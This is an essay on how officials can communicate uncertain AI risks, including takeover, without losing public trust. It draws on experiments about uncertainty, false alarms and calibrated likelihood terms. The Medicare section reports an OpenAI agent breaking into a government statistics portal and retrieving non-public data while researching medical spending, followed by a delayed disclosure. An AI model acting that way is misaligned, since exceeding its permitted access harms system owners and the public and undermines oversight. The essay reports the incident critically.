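Some of the same researchers repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower.

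The effects followed the same pattern as before but were smaller. On a seven-point scale, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points and the caveat by 0.26. The caveat also reduced trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect. The caveat's effect on trust in the number was −0.19 standard deviations, about a third of the earlier pooled estimate.

People may have reacted less because they already assumed that figures for a new disease were uncertain. The effect on trust in the source was also so small that the researchers could detect it only by combining the data from all 12 countries. A drop of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale would be hard to notice in practice.

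All of these numbers described the present or the past, but most worries about AI concern the future. Kerr and colleagues compared the two in a second experiment, in May 2020, with 2,309 people in Britain. Some read that an average of about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, and others read that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week. People might forgive uncertainty more readily in a forecast, since nobody can observe the future yet, or they might dismiss the forecast as guesswork.

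People who saw the forecast with a range or with no caveat thought it less certain than the current figure, but they trusted it and its source about as much. The vague caveat reduced trust in both the forecast and the current figure. Unlike in the first experiment, nothing reduced trust in the source, not even the vague caveat.

The comparison between present and future is imperfect because the two ranges differed in width. The researchers used real figures to avoid misleading people during a pandemic, and the range was 439 to 698 deaths for the past week but 371 to 1,081 for the coming week, nearly three times as wide. Forecasting deaths a week ahead is also much easier than forecasting AI ten years ahead. The forecasters had fresh data and several models, and anyone could check their forecast within days.

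Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment that found more harm. People who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. That result seems unusual. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found no effect individually.

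### When experts disagree

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) suggest that earlier results look inconsistent partly because researchers used "uncertainty" to mean different things. They reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted the experiments by the kind of uncertainty in the message.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effects in the review |
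|---|---|---|
| Technical | A range, or a stated probability | Positive or none |
| Deficient | "Much remains unknown and more research is needed" | Mixed |
| Scientific | Today's best knowledge may change | Mixed, with few tests |
| Consensus | Experts disagree, or studies conflict | Often negative, never positive |

"Positive" here means that people found a message more credible or became more willing to follow its advice. Disagreement among experts accounted for most of the negative effects. Gustafson and Rice suggest that people prefer ambiguity to conflict, and that hearing about disagreement gives them a direct reason to doubt the claim.

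The contrast with numerical ranges is slightly oversimplified. The review's table includes a 1995 study by Johnson and Slovic in which a range increased trust in the source but lowered ratings of its expertise. In the pooled results from van der Bles and colleagues, ranges also slightly reduced trust in the number.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Disagreement made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations and technical uncertainty by 0.15, but neither affected credibility. Epistemic uncertainty, the type closest to an admitted gap in knowledge, increased credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. Hearing about disagreement therefore seems to make people less convinced by a claim, but doesn't usually make them think worse of the person who made it.

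Some of the negative effects of expert disagreement in the 2020 review may not be harmful. The review's table lists 17 publications that found a negative effect. In ten of them, people came to think that experts were less certain, which is a correct conclusion to draw from hearing that experts disagree. People found the message or its source less credible in only four.

That conclusion is dangerous when the disagreement is false or exaggerated. Several of the 17 publications were about vaccines or climate change, on which the great majority of relevant scientists agree. A parent who wrongly believes that doctors are divided over a vaccine may leave a child unprotected. But experts are divided over AI takeover, so an audience that becomes less sure what experts think has become better informed.

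Who admits the uncertainty may also matter. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news about cancer research. They rated a scientist as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientist mentioned the study's limits. In a Canadian experiment on tap water by Markon and Lemyre, by contrast, disagreement reduced trust in the source. Officials may therefore do better to explain the limits of their own evidence than to leave opponents to reveal them.

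The audience's existing views can even reverse the effect. Aklin and Urpelainen told people that different shares of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, agreed about an environmental policy. More agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion. The effect also varies by subject. In an experiment by Gustafson and Rice (2019), expert disagreement had small negative effects for climate change but none for the labelling of genetically modified food.

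### Uncertainty with and without limits

A range sets limits on what might happen, but for some risks nobody can honestly set limits. A climate experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues compared these two kinds of uncertainty. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), 1,174 American adults read a prediction about sea level over the next hundred years. Some read only that it would rise by about 4 feet. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third group read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

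The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both the best and worst cases than among those who read only the single figure. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. This may be because a speaker who mentions only the worst case sounds as if she is trying to frighten people, but the experiment didn't test this.

Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways", which removed the benefit of the range. Among people who read both the range and this sentence, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the single figure, but Gustafson and Rice classify the combined message as having no significant effect. It is safer to conclude that the extra sentence cancelled the gain, and that trust in scientists may have been no lower than if they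 had mentioned no uncertainty.

The storm-surge message changed the kind of uncertainty, but it also introduced a new danger by telling people that storms would push water further inland. Some people may have disliked the gloomier prediction or thought the scientists were piling on bad news. Howe's team would have needed a message about storm damage with clear limits to separate these reactions from the effect of the uncertainty itself.

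Howe and colleagues found that giving a range increased trust, but van der Bles and colleagues never found such an increase. People's expectations might explain the difference. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account by one of Howe's team, points out that people already expect the actual temperature to differ somewhat from the single figure in a weather forecast. A single figure for sea level in a hundred years may therefore sound overconfident, whereas people expect a government to know how many citizens are out of work. However, a range did not increase trust in the COVID-19 forecast, so adding a range doesn't make every claim about the future more credible.

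### When honesty lowers acceptance

Officials usually want more than trust. They want people to take a vaccine or support a law, and candour can make that harder.

The best-known demonstration is *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021). In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, they compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. People who were told about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who got vague reassurance. The vague message didn't increase acceptance, and it strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

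Vagueness therefore reduced trust in the authorities and gained them little. Stressing only the vaccine's real strengths would still have withheld information that people needed to decide for themselves, though it would have been more tempting because it can raise uptake without false claims. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some advocates consider openness an ethical duty, regardless of its effect on people's beliefs.

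Survey evidence supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports survey answers from 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed messages they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. People who already distrusted vaccines had a reason to blame the authorities, so these answers can't show what caused their scepticism.

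The vaccine results apply most directly to admitting the drawbacks of an AI policy. A minister who proposes compulsory safety tests could admit that they will delay some useful products and may miss some dangers. Voters might then support the policy less but trust her more. Petersen and colleagues' experiments don't show how people would respond if she admitted that nobody knows how likely a takeover is, because that uncertainty is about the threat rather than the policy.

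How a government should weigh acceptance against trust also depends on whether it will need that trust later. An official who only has to win one vote may be tempted to leave out the drawbacks. A testing institute that expects to issue warnings for decades has more reason to accept a loss of support now, because people will decide whether to believe each warning.

### How far this applies to AI

None of the experiments described so far tested a message about AI risk, so officials have to judge how similar their case is to the ones tested. AI risks involve several kinds of uncertainty, and some are much closer to the tested cases than others.

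| Uncertain question about AI | Closest tested case | What happened to trust | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the employment gap for young workers? | A range around an unemployment figure | Little or no loss | High |
| Did AI cause the gap? | Scientists admit a gap in their knowledge | Mixed results; slightly higher credibility on average | Moderate |
| Can people control much more capable systems? | Experts disagree | A less convincing claim; little average change in credibility | Moderate |
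| How likely is a takeover? | Storm damage that nobody can predict | The benefit of giving a range disappeared | Low |

An official can therefore state the uncertainty in jobs data or test results with some confidence that doing so won't damage her credibility. Uncertainty about AI takeover is harder to state, because no measurement or accepted model would produce a range.

In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment between roughly 1% and 25%. A government official could accurately report this range as a description of what the researchers believe, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. The range therefore differs from one around an unemployment figure, which shows where the true number probably lies, given how statisticians collected the data.

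Listeners might hear such a spread as disagreement among experts rather than as a range. *When Scientists Disagree* gives an example from climate science. A communicator can say that some scientists expect the sea to rise by 4 inches and others by 8, or that scientists expect a rise of between 4 and 16 inches. The first wording draws attention to disagreement and the second to the limits of an estimate. An official who described disagreement about AI as a range might lose less trust at first, but she would make the experts look more united than they are.

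The width of the range may matter less than it seems. In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, the top of the range was more than twelve times the bottom, but the range did not significantly reduce trust when people also saw a best estimate. An official could use the AI survey's median, 10%, in the same way, but would have to make clear that it is the middle of a set of opinions, or people may take it for a calculation.

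Another difference is that few Americans already trust the federal government to make decisions about AI. People who distrust a government might take an admission of uncertainty as proof of incompetence, or they might be pleasantly surprised by it. The migration experiment suggests that prior attitudes needn't change how people respond to uncertainty, but it measured attitudes to immigration, not the government.

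Two recent experiments involve AI, but neither measures trust in an official who warns about it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about using chatbots for health information on 500 people. Detailed warnings reduced trust in the chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a standard disclaimer. The warnings were meant to reduce that trust, and a patient can trust a chatbot less because she trusts the person who warned her about it.

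In the other experiment, Chen, Zhang and Cao (2025) had 547 Chinese participants discuss genetically modified technology with a chatbot (*Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction*). When the chatbot expressed a lot of uncertainty, participants trusted the information and its source less and saw more risk in the technology, but they had longer conversations. Uncertainty may make people want to find out more, which would help an official who can answer their questions. However, people may judge an uncertain chatbot differently from an uncertain minister.

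A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show each person one of four versions of an official statement about loss of control: one that doesn't mention uncertainty, one that gives the spread of expert estimates, one that explains why experts disagree, and one that admits nobody can calculate the probability. They could then ask whether people believed the claim, trusted the official and supported a particular policy. Repeating the test with a statement about jobs would show whether people react differently when the uncertain risk is takeover.

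### Doubt as a tactic

Even if officials lose no trust by admitting uncertainty, their opponents can use the admission to delay regulation. The tobacco industry did this for decades. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product." The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later called a small group of scientists "merchants of doubt" for helping to delay action on smoking and climate change by insisting that the science was unsettled.

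A projection can be attacked even when it includes a range. One report projected 39 inches of sea-level rise in North Carolina by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* describes how local conservative groups, worried about the economic damage from such a projection, ran an effective campaign against policies based on it. The article blames the projection for being too precise. That may have made it easier to attack, but the groups would probably have objected to any projection that threatened coastal property.

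Uncertainty about AI takeover is even easier to exploit. The tobacco industry had to exaggerate disagreement among scientists, but a company that wants to avoid rules on advanced AI can quote respected researchers who sincerely think takeover is implausible. It can then argue that governments should wait until experts agree, which may be too late if the danger is real.

The usual reply is that hiding the uncertainty would make the official more vulnerable. Anyone can quickly find experts who disagree about AI takeover, so an opponent could easily show that she had overstated the case. Sander van der Linden, who worked on the BBC experiment, adds in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that disinformation "often appears definitive". If he is right, honest speakers can distinguish themselves by admitting what they don't know.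 But the experiments found that in most cases, admitting uncertainty by giving a range at best preserves trust, so this advantage may be small.

A better reply is to challenge the assumption that governments should act only when they are certain. Tobacco companies benefited from doubt because many people accepted that assumption. Governments build flood defences without knowing when the next flood will come. An official can defend modest precautions against AI takeover in the same way, as Price does with his "big bang, low bar" rule.

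Officials can also warn people about the tactic in advance, an approach psychologists call inoculation. Gustafson and Rice cover two climate experiments, by Cook and colleagues and by van der Linden and colleagues, in which messages that cast doubt on scientific agreement made people think scientists were less certain. An advance warning could eliminate this effect.

That method worked because climate scientists really did agree. An official can't honestly tell people that reports of disagreement about AI takeover are a trick, but she can warn them about people who use that disagreement to cast doubt on well-established facts. For example, experts agree that the Hugging Face attack happened, even though they disagree about what it implies for the future.

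Supporters of regulation can exploit uncertainty too. A campaigner could defend almost any restriction, however expensive or ineffective, by arguing that nobody can rule out extinction. But a company that opposes independent testing or compulsory incident reports because the evidence is incomplete is opposing measures that would provide more evidence.

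## What happens to trust when officials turn out to be wrong

Most experiments on admitting uncertainty end before participants learn whether the statement was right. In real life, people often find out, sometimes years later. An official can be wrong by warning of a harm that never comes (a false alarm) or by telling people they are safe from a harm that later comes (a false reassurance).

An official can't avoid both false alarms and missed dangers just by being more careful. Waiting for strong evidence before warning people reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers, and warning early does the opposite. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. After a false alarm, people have taken precautions they didn't need and may ignore the next warning. After a false reassurance, they have gone without protection they might have wanted, and some may have died.

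### British beef

In 1986 British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. For most of the next ten years, ministers told the public that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The variant has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

A judge, Lord Phillips, led an inquiry into BSE that reported in October 2000. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown (2000), quoted its main findings in his *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*. The inquiry found that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction". Phillips nonetheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread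 to humans, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* was harsher, reporting that the government had "misled the public for years". Both accounts can be right, because people can mislead others with statements they believe. Ministers had banned from human food the parts of cattle most likely to carry the disease, so the claim that beef was safe depended on slaughterhouses removing those parts. According to The Independent, Phillips said officials repeatedly reassured the public without always giving the reason. Some of the safety measures were also poorly enforced. Shoppers who heard only that beef was safe had no reason to ask whether slaughterhouses were following the rules.

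Unlikely harms sometimes occur, so the deaths don't prove that the government's estimate was unreasonable at the time. But ministers spoke as if they could not be wrong. *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (BBC News, 2000) reports that Stephen Dorrell, a former health secretary, had said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" and later admitted this was a mistake. If he had said the risk was probably very small and explained what the government was doing about it, the 1996 announcement would still have been terrible news but would not have contradicted him.

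Officials avoided that kind of statement because they expected panic. The inquiry found that they "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude" as their own, as quoted by The Independent. In a House of Commons debate, an MP said ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a link to human health, and had not told the public (Hansard, 2001). The fear of panic had some basis, since a collapse in beef sales would have ruined farmers over a risk that most people handling BSE thought remote. Phillips's inquiry recommended taking reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks and being open about those risks, according to a summary by the Health Foundation.

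The inquiry's conclusion about trust is a judgment on one episode, and nobody can test what would have happened in 1996 if ministers had been franker. People would probably have lost some trust in the government once beef turned out to be dangerous, whatever ministers had told them.

### When new evidence contradicts an announcement

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022) reports an experiment that made that comparison on a small scale. In November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine.

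Half the participants, chosen at random, read an announcement in which the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and said it would significantly reduce infections and allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research, published a week later, put effectiveness closer to 40%.

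Before the new research appeared, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to take the vaccine. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had read the confident announcement, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. The average person who had read the uncertain announcement then trusted the representative more than about 63% of those who had read the confident one did.

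Both representatives were wrong, since 40% lies outside the 50% to 70% range. Admitting uncertainty therefore seems to have protected the speaker even when her error was bigger than she had allowed for.

The effect on vaccination was weaker. Willingness to take the vaccine fell more in the confident group, but the final gap between the groups was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). The uncertain announcement differed from the confident one in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the cautious promises helped most. Participants read about the "week later" within minutes of the first announcement, and most already had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic.

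Earlier studies that Batteux and colleagues cite mostly agree. People who learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the intelligence forecasts put less blame on forecasters who had admitted uncertainty. Investors likewise had less trust in financial forecasters who had been wrong without acknowledging uncertainty, but they did not withdraw their money. However, a study of geological forecasts found no sign that certain and uncertain forecasters lost different amounts of credibility after an unlikely event.

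### How much false alarms cost

Much of the research on false alarms comes from people who study weather, because forecasters issue many warnings and soon find out whether they were right. By some estimates, three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a computer. They paid a large penalty if they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the computer recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

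Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, as the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest, but also when false alarms were very rare. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Very few false alarms can be a bad sign. Suppose salting the roads costs £1,000 and an icy night without salt costs £10,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. If a council salts on every night with a 20% chance of ice, four out of five of those nights will be ice-free, but every decision to salt will have been sensible. A council that wanted no false alarms would have to wait until ice was nearly certain, leaving roads untreated on many dangerous nights. When a forecast includes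 the probability, people can see that a warning followed by a mild night needn't have been a mistake.

False alarms can still reduce trust. In a 2003 study by Kahn and Luce, women who imagined getting a false positive from a mammogram reported less trust and were more likely to say they would delay their next one. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that people become less likely to act on warnings about a hazard after many false alarms, but that openness from the responsible agencies can reduce scepticism.

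Stronger language doesn't solve the problem. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes how officials warned Gulf Coast residents that they faced "certain death" from Hurricane Ike in 2008. About 40% of those under evacuation orders stayed anyway. Most of them survived, so residents will presumably be less likely to believe the next such warning.

The weather experiments apply only partly to AI. A road manager learns by morning whether the road froze, and after a few dozen nights she has a fair idea of how good the forecasts are. People have had no such chance to judge AI takeover warnings by checking dozens of them against what happened.

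### Warnings and forecasts about AI so far

The most famous alleged false alarm about AI came from OpenAI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing English. It released only a small version because its staff worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. They called the decision an experiment and said they weren't sure it was right, but many headlines described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

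GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and critics still cite it as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. But OpenAI had warned only that people might misuse the model, and for most of the staged release few people had the full version. People have since used stronger models for all three purposes OpenAI warned about. The staged release was therefore too cautious for GPT-2, but OpenAI was roughly right about where the technology was going. The delay also did little harm, since researchers had to wait only nine months for the full model.

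Warnings about the 2024 elections look more like a false alarm. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because so many countries were about to vote and AI had made fakes easy to produce. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute later found no evidence that AI content had measurably changed the results of the major elections they studied, though they had little data on how it affected voters. The claim that AI would decide elections went beyond the evidence then and still does, but a warning about fake recordings would have been correct, because some did circulate and harm individual candidates.

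Forecasts of AI's abilities have been wrong in both directions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that wasn't true of the software industry as a whole, although Amodei said in October that it was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He and his critics could both claim to be right because he had never specified whose code he meant.

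Other forecasters expected progress to be much slower than it was. In 2022, specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave AI about a 9% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave it about 2%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One miss would prove little, because things with a 9% chance do happen, but both groups had also given low odds to the scores AI later reached on three other tests.

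AI researchers have revised their estimates too. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. That date moved to 2047 a year later and to 2042 in the latest survey. An official who relied on the 2022 date would have expected about 18 years more than researchers now estimate.

These errors are a reason to doubt precise dates. They don't show whether experts overestimate or underestimate the chance of a takeover, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether people can control it.

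### The Medicare breach

In Australia, OpenAI lost credibility by saying nothing about a breach. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs at the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

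The prime minister's office heard of the breach 38 days after OpenAI recorded it. OpenAI accounts for 29 days of that delay and the government for the other nine, though the email might have reached senior officials faster if OpenAI had addressed it to a named person.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), adding that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". That suggests OpenAI had waited until it knew more, which is an understandable way to avoid a false alarm. But waiting left a government website with a flaw that other attackers could have found, while a false alarm would have taken the agency's security staff a few days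 to check.

The breach itself seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. Much of the anger was about the delay. Nobody can say how much the delay reduced trust, because Australians were already wary of AI. In a survey by JWS Research that August, before the public knew about the breach, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

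The political consequences are easier to see. On 10 November, Albanese said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties (Jose, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been free to decide whether to disclose such breaches, had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report them.

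The same day, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles took a risk of his own by reassuring the public about cybersecurity. He said the government's review had found the country's protections to be "really good" and that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" about that, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government had published the review's 18 recommendations but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons. In October, agencies had taken several government websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in the software behind them. The public can't check Marles's claim, though he may be right and there may be good reasons for secrecy. After another serious breach, people would remember his assurance much as they remembered Dorrell's words about beef.

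### Why a quiet year proves little

People could check the warnings about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections within a year or so. Warnings about takeover are much harder to judge afterwards because they usually concern a small probability spread over many years.

Suppose an expert says that some catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of five years without the catastrophe is about 90% (0.98⁵). A newspaper would be unfair to mock the expert after five quiet years, because she had thought that outcome by far the most likely.

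The table shows how this changes with the size of the claimed risk. The last column gives the fewest consecutive quiet years that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the claim were true.

| Claimed risk per year | Chance of five quiet years | Quiet years needed to cast serious doubt on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 2% | 90% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | about 3,000 |

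Quiet years are evidence against a warning, and they are stronger evidence when the warning claimed a higher risk. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the view that the yearly risk is 2% and a 50% chance to the view that there is no risk. After five quiet years, she should still give the 2% view a chance of about 47%. If the first view had instead put the yearly risk at 50%, she should now give it only about 3%.

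Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk of human extinction within ten years is close to the 2% case. If the risk were exactly 10% and the same each year, it would be about 1% a year. There would then be a 90% chance of no extinction by 2036, so human survival to that year would not show that he was wrong.

LeClerc describes evidence that events seem less likely to people who experience a series of outcomes than to people who only read the probability. Repeated false alarms may strengthen this effect, LeClerc suggests. Someone who has heard warnings of AI catastrophe every year since 2023 without seeing one may come to feel that the danger has gone away, even though the evidence has barely changed.

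The same arithmetic should make people uncomfortable with the warnings themselves. If it takes 149 years without a catastrophe to cast serious doubt on a claim that the risk is 2% a year, someone who makes that claim runs almost no risk of being proved wrong in her lifetime. She could have said 0.1% instead, and for decades nobody could tell from the record which figure was better. Extinction makes this worse because nobody would be left to record that the warning was right, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or tiny.

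The assumption that the risk stays constant is also doubtful for AI. The absence of a takeover in 2025 is evidence about that year's systems, and people who fear a takeover mostly worry about more capable ones. Their objection is reasonable, but they could repeat it every year, which makes the claim even harder to test.

Researchers can test some of the claims that lead up to the warning. A person who expects a takeover can say what she expects to see first, such as agents that knowingly exceed their instructions, and by what date, and a sceptic can name something he thinks AI systems will not do. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a takeover, but it should count somewhat in her favour because she would have predicted that kind of event and many sceptics would not. Researchers can also check many forecasts from the same person. If she gives a 2% chance to each of 100 unrelated events,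 about two should happen. If ten do, officials have reason to think that her other low estimates are also too low.

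## How to word an official statement about an uncertain AI risk

Researchers can score a forecast only if its wording commits the forecaster to a definite claim. "AI could escape human control" does not, because "could" fits every probability above zero. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have the same problem when they report to governments. To reduce it, both use calibrated language, which is a small set of agreed words for likelihood or confidence, each tied to a stated range or standard of evidence.

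### Words with numbers attached

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a scale of seven terms for likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale and the rules for using it. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the "probability yardstick", British intelligence analysts' own scale.

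| IPCC term | Range | British yardstick term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
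| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |

An official who confuses the scales can say something she doesn't mean. A 60% chance is "likely" on the British yardstick but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. "Realistic possibility" is the easiest phrase to misuse when writing about AI. In ordinary speech it can describe a danger that has a few per cent chance of happening, but on the yardstick it means a chance of at least 40%. A minister who called AI takeover a realistic possibility in a paper that followed the yardstick would be telling colleagues it was nearly as likely as not.

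Both systems rate confidence separately from likelihood. Someone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If she also gives a 50% chance of winning to a candidate she has never heard of, her confidence in that estimate should be very low. IPCC authors judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement about it (low, medium or high), and use both judgments to choose among five levels of confidence. British analysts choose high, moderate or low confidence based on their information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

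Under the IPCC's rules, authors should not give a likelihood in some cases. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only their ratings of evidence and agreement. When scientists barely understand or can't measure the processes that determine an outcome, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to explain what the outcome depends on and which indicators to watch. Authors may base a likelihood on a survey of experts only if they have high confidence in the result. They should never use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

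An official who followed the IPCC's rules would write "limited evidence, low agreement" about AI takeover and give no likelihood, even though surveys of AI researchers contain many numerical estimates.

### How readers understand the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers share them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them altered, and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. "Very unlikely" was supposed to mean less than 10%, but among people who saw no number in the sentence, the median answer was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". "Very likely" was supposed to mean more than 90%, but a quarter of participants put it below 70%.

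Letting some participants open a table that defined the terms helped only a little. Printing the range beside the term in the sentence helped more. The median answer for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of answers outside the intended range fell from 53% to 41%.

The sentences may have caused some of these errors. In one, participants had to interpret a double negative, that it is very unlikely that heatwaves will *not* become more frequent. But Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a much larger study that found the same pattern, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them, rising to 40% when they also saw the numbers.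 Carnegie Mellon University adds that for the most extreme terms, showing the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings.

Printing the number is worthwhile, but most readers who saw it still misunderstood. Such misunderstandings matter most for rare disasters. An official who writes "very unlikely" and means 2% may leave some people thinking the chance is one in three, which would alarm them far more than the number would.

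Officials don't always follow their own scales, either. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that intelligence analysts used many different phrases for uncertainty, but not all the standard ones. The British public already sees one set of fixed terms in official terrorism warnings. According to ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), the level in May was "severe", which means an attack is "highly likely". The definition gives no numerical probability or time period, so a summer without an attack can't show whether the level was right.

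A likelihood term can also affect what readers believe about the experts. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, British participants gave "unlikely" and "there is a small probability" similar meanings (19% and 15% on average). But 53% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% of those who read "a small probability". The researchers recommend the positive phrase, "a small probability". That is good advice for a climate finding that most scientists accept, but an official who used that phrase to make experts look united about AI takeover would mislead people.

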